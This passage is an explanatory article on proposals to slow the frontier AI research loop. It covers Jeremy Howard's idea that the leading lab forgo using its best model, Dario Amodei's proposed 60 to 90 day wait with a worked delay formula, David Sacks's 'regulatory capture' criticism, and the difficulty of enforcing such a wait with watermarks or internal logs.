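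Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, proposed the reverse. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard opposes slowing AI development, but argued that a company that wants to slow it should start with itself. Howard also claimed that the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The new leader would then have to stop using its own best model for that research, so the rule would keep companies closer together without necessarily slowing them down.

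### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a limit that would also apply to the leading laboratory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would make a frontier laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

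The delay would be shorter than the wait if researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime. If the new model makes them s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days delays the next model by

W × (1 − 1/s)

days. With a wait of 75 days and a new model that doubles their speed, the delay is about 38 days. A project that would have taken 180 days then takes 21% longer. If AI had already cut the project to 90 days, the same wait would make it 42% longer. A fixed wait therefore has a larger effect as the loop speeds up, which no watermark is likely to achieve, because a laboratory can switch off its own.

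David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge fits the assessments and inspections better than the wait, because large companies can more easily afford to be assessed and inspected, whereas the wait most disadvantages whichever laboratory has just built a much stronger model.

Enforcing it would be difficult because an inspector would need to know when researchers first used the new model to build its successor. Watermarks would be poor evidence, because much of that work is code and the laboratory controls the sampler. Internal logs would be better evidence, but evaluators inside the laboratory would have to check them against the work its researchers and agents had done.
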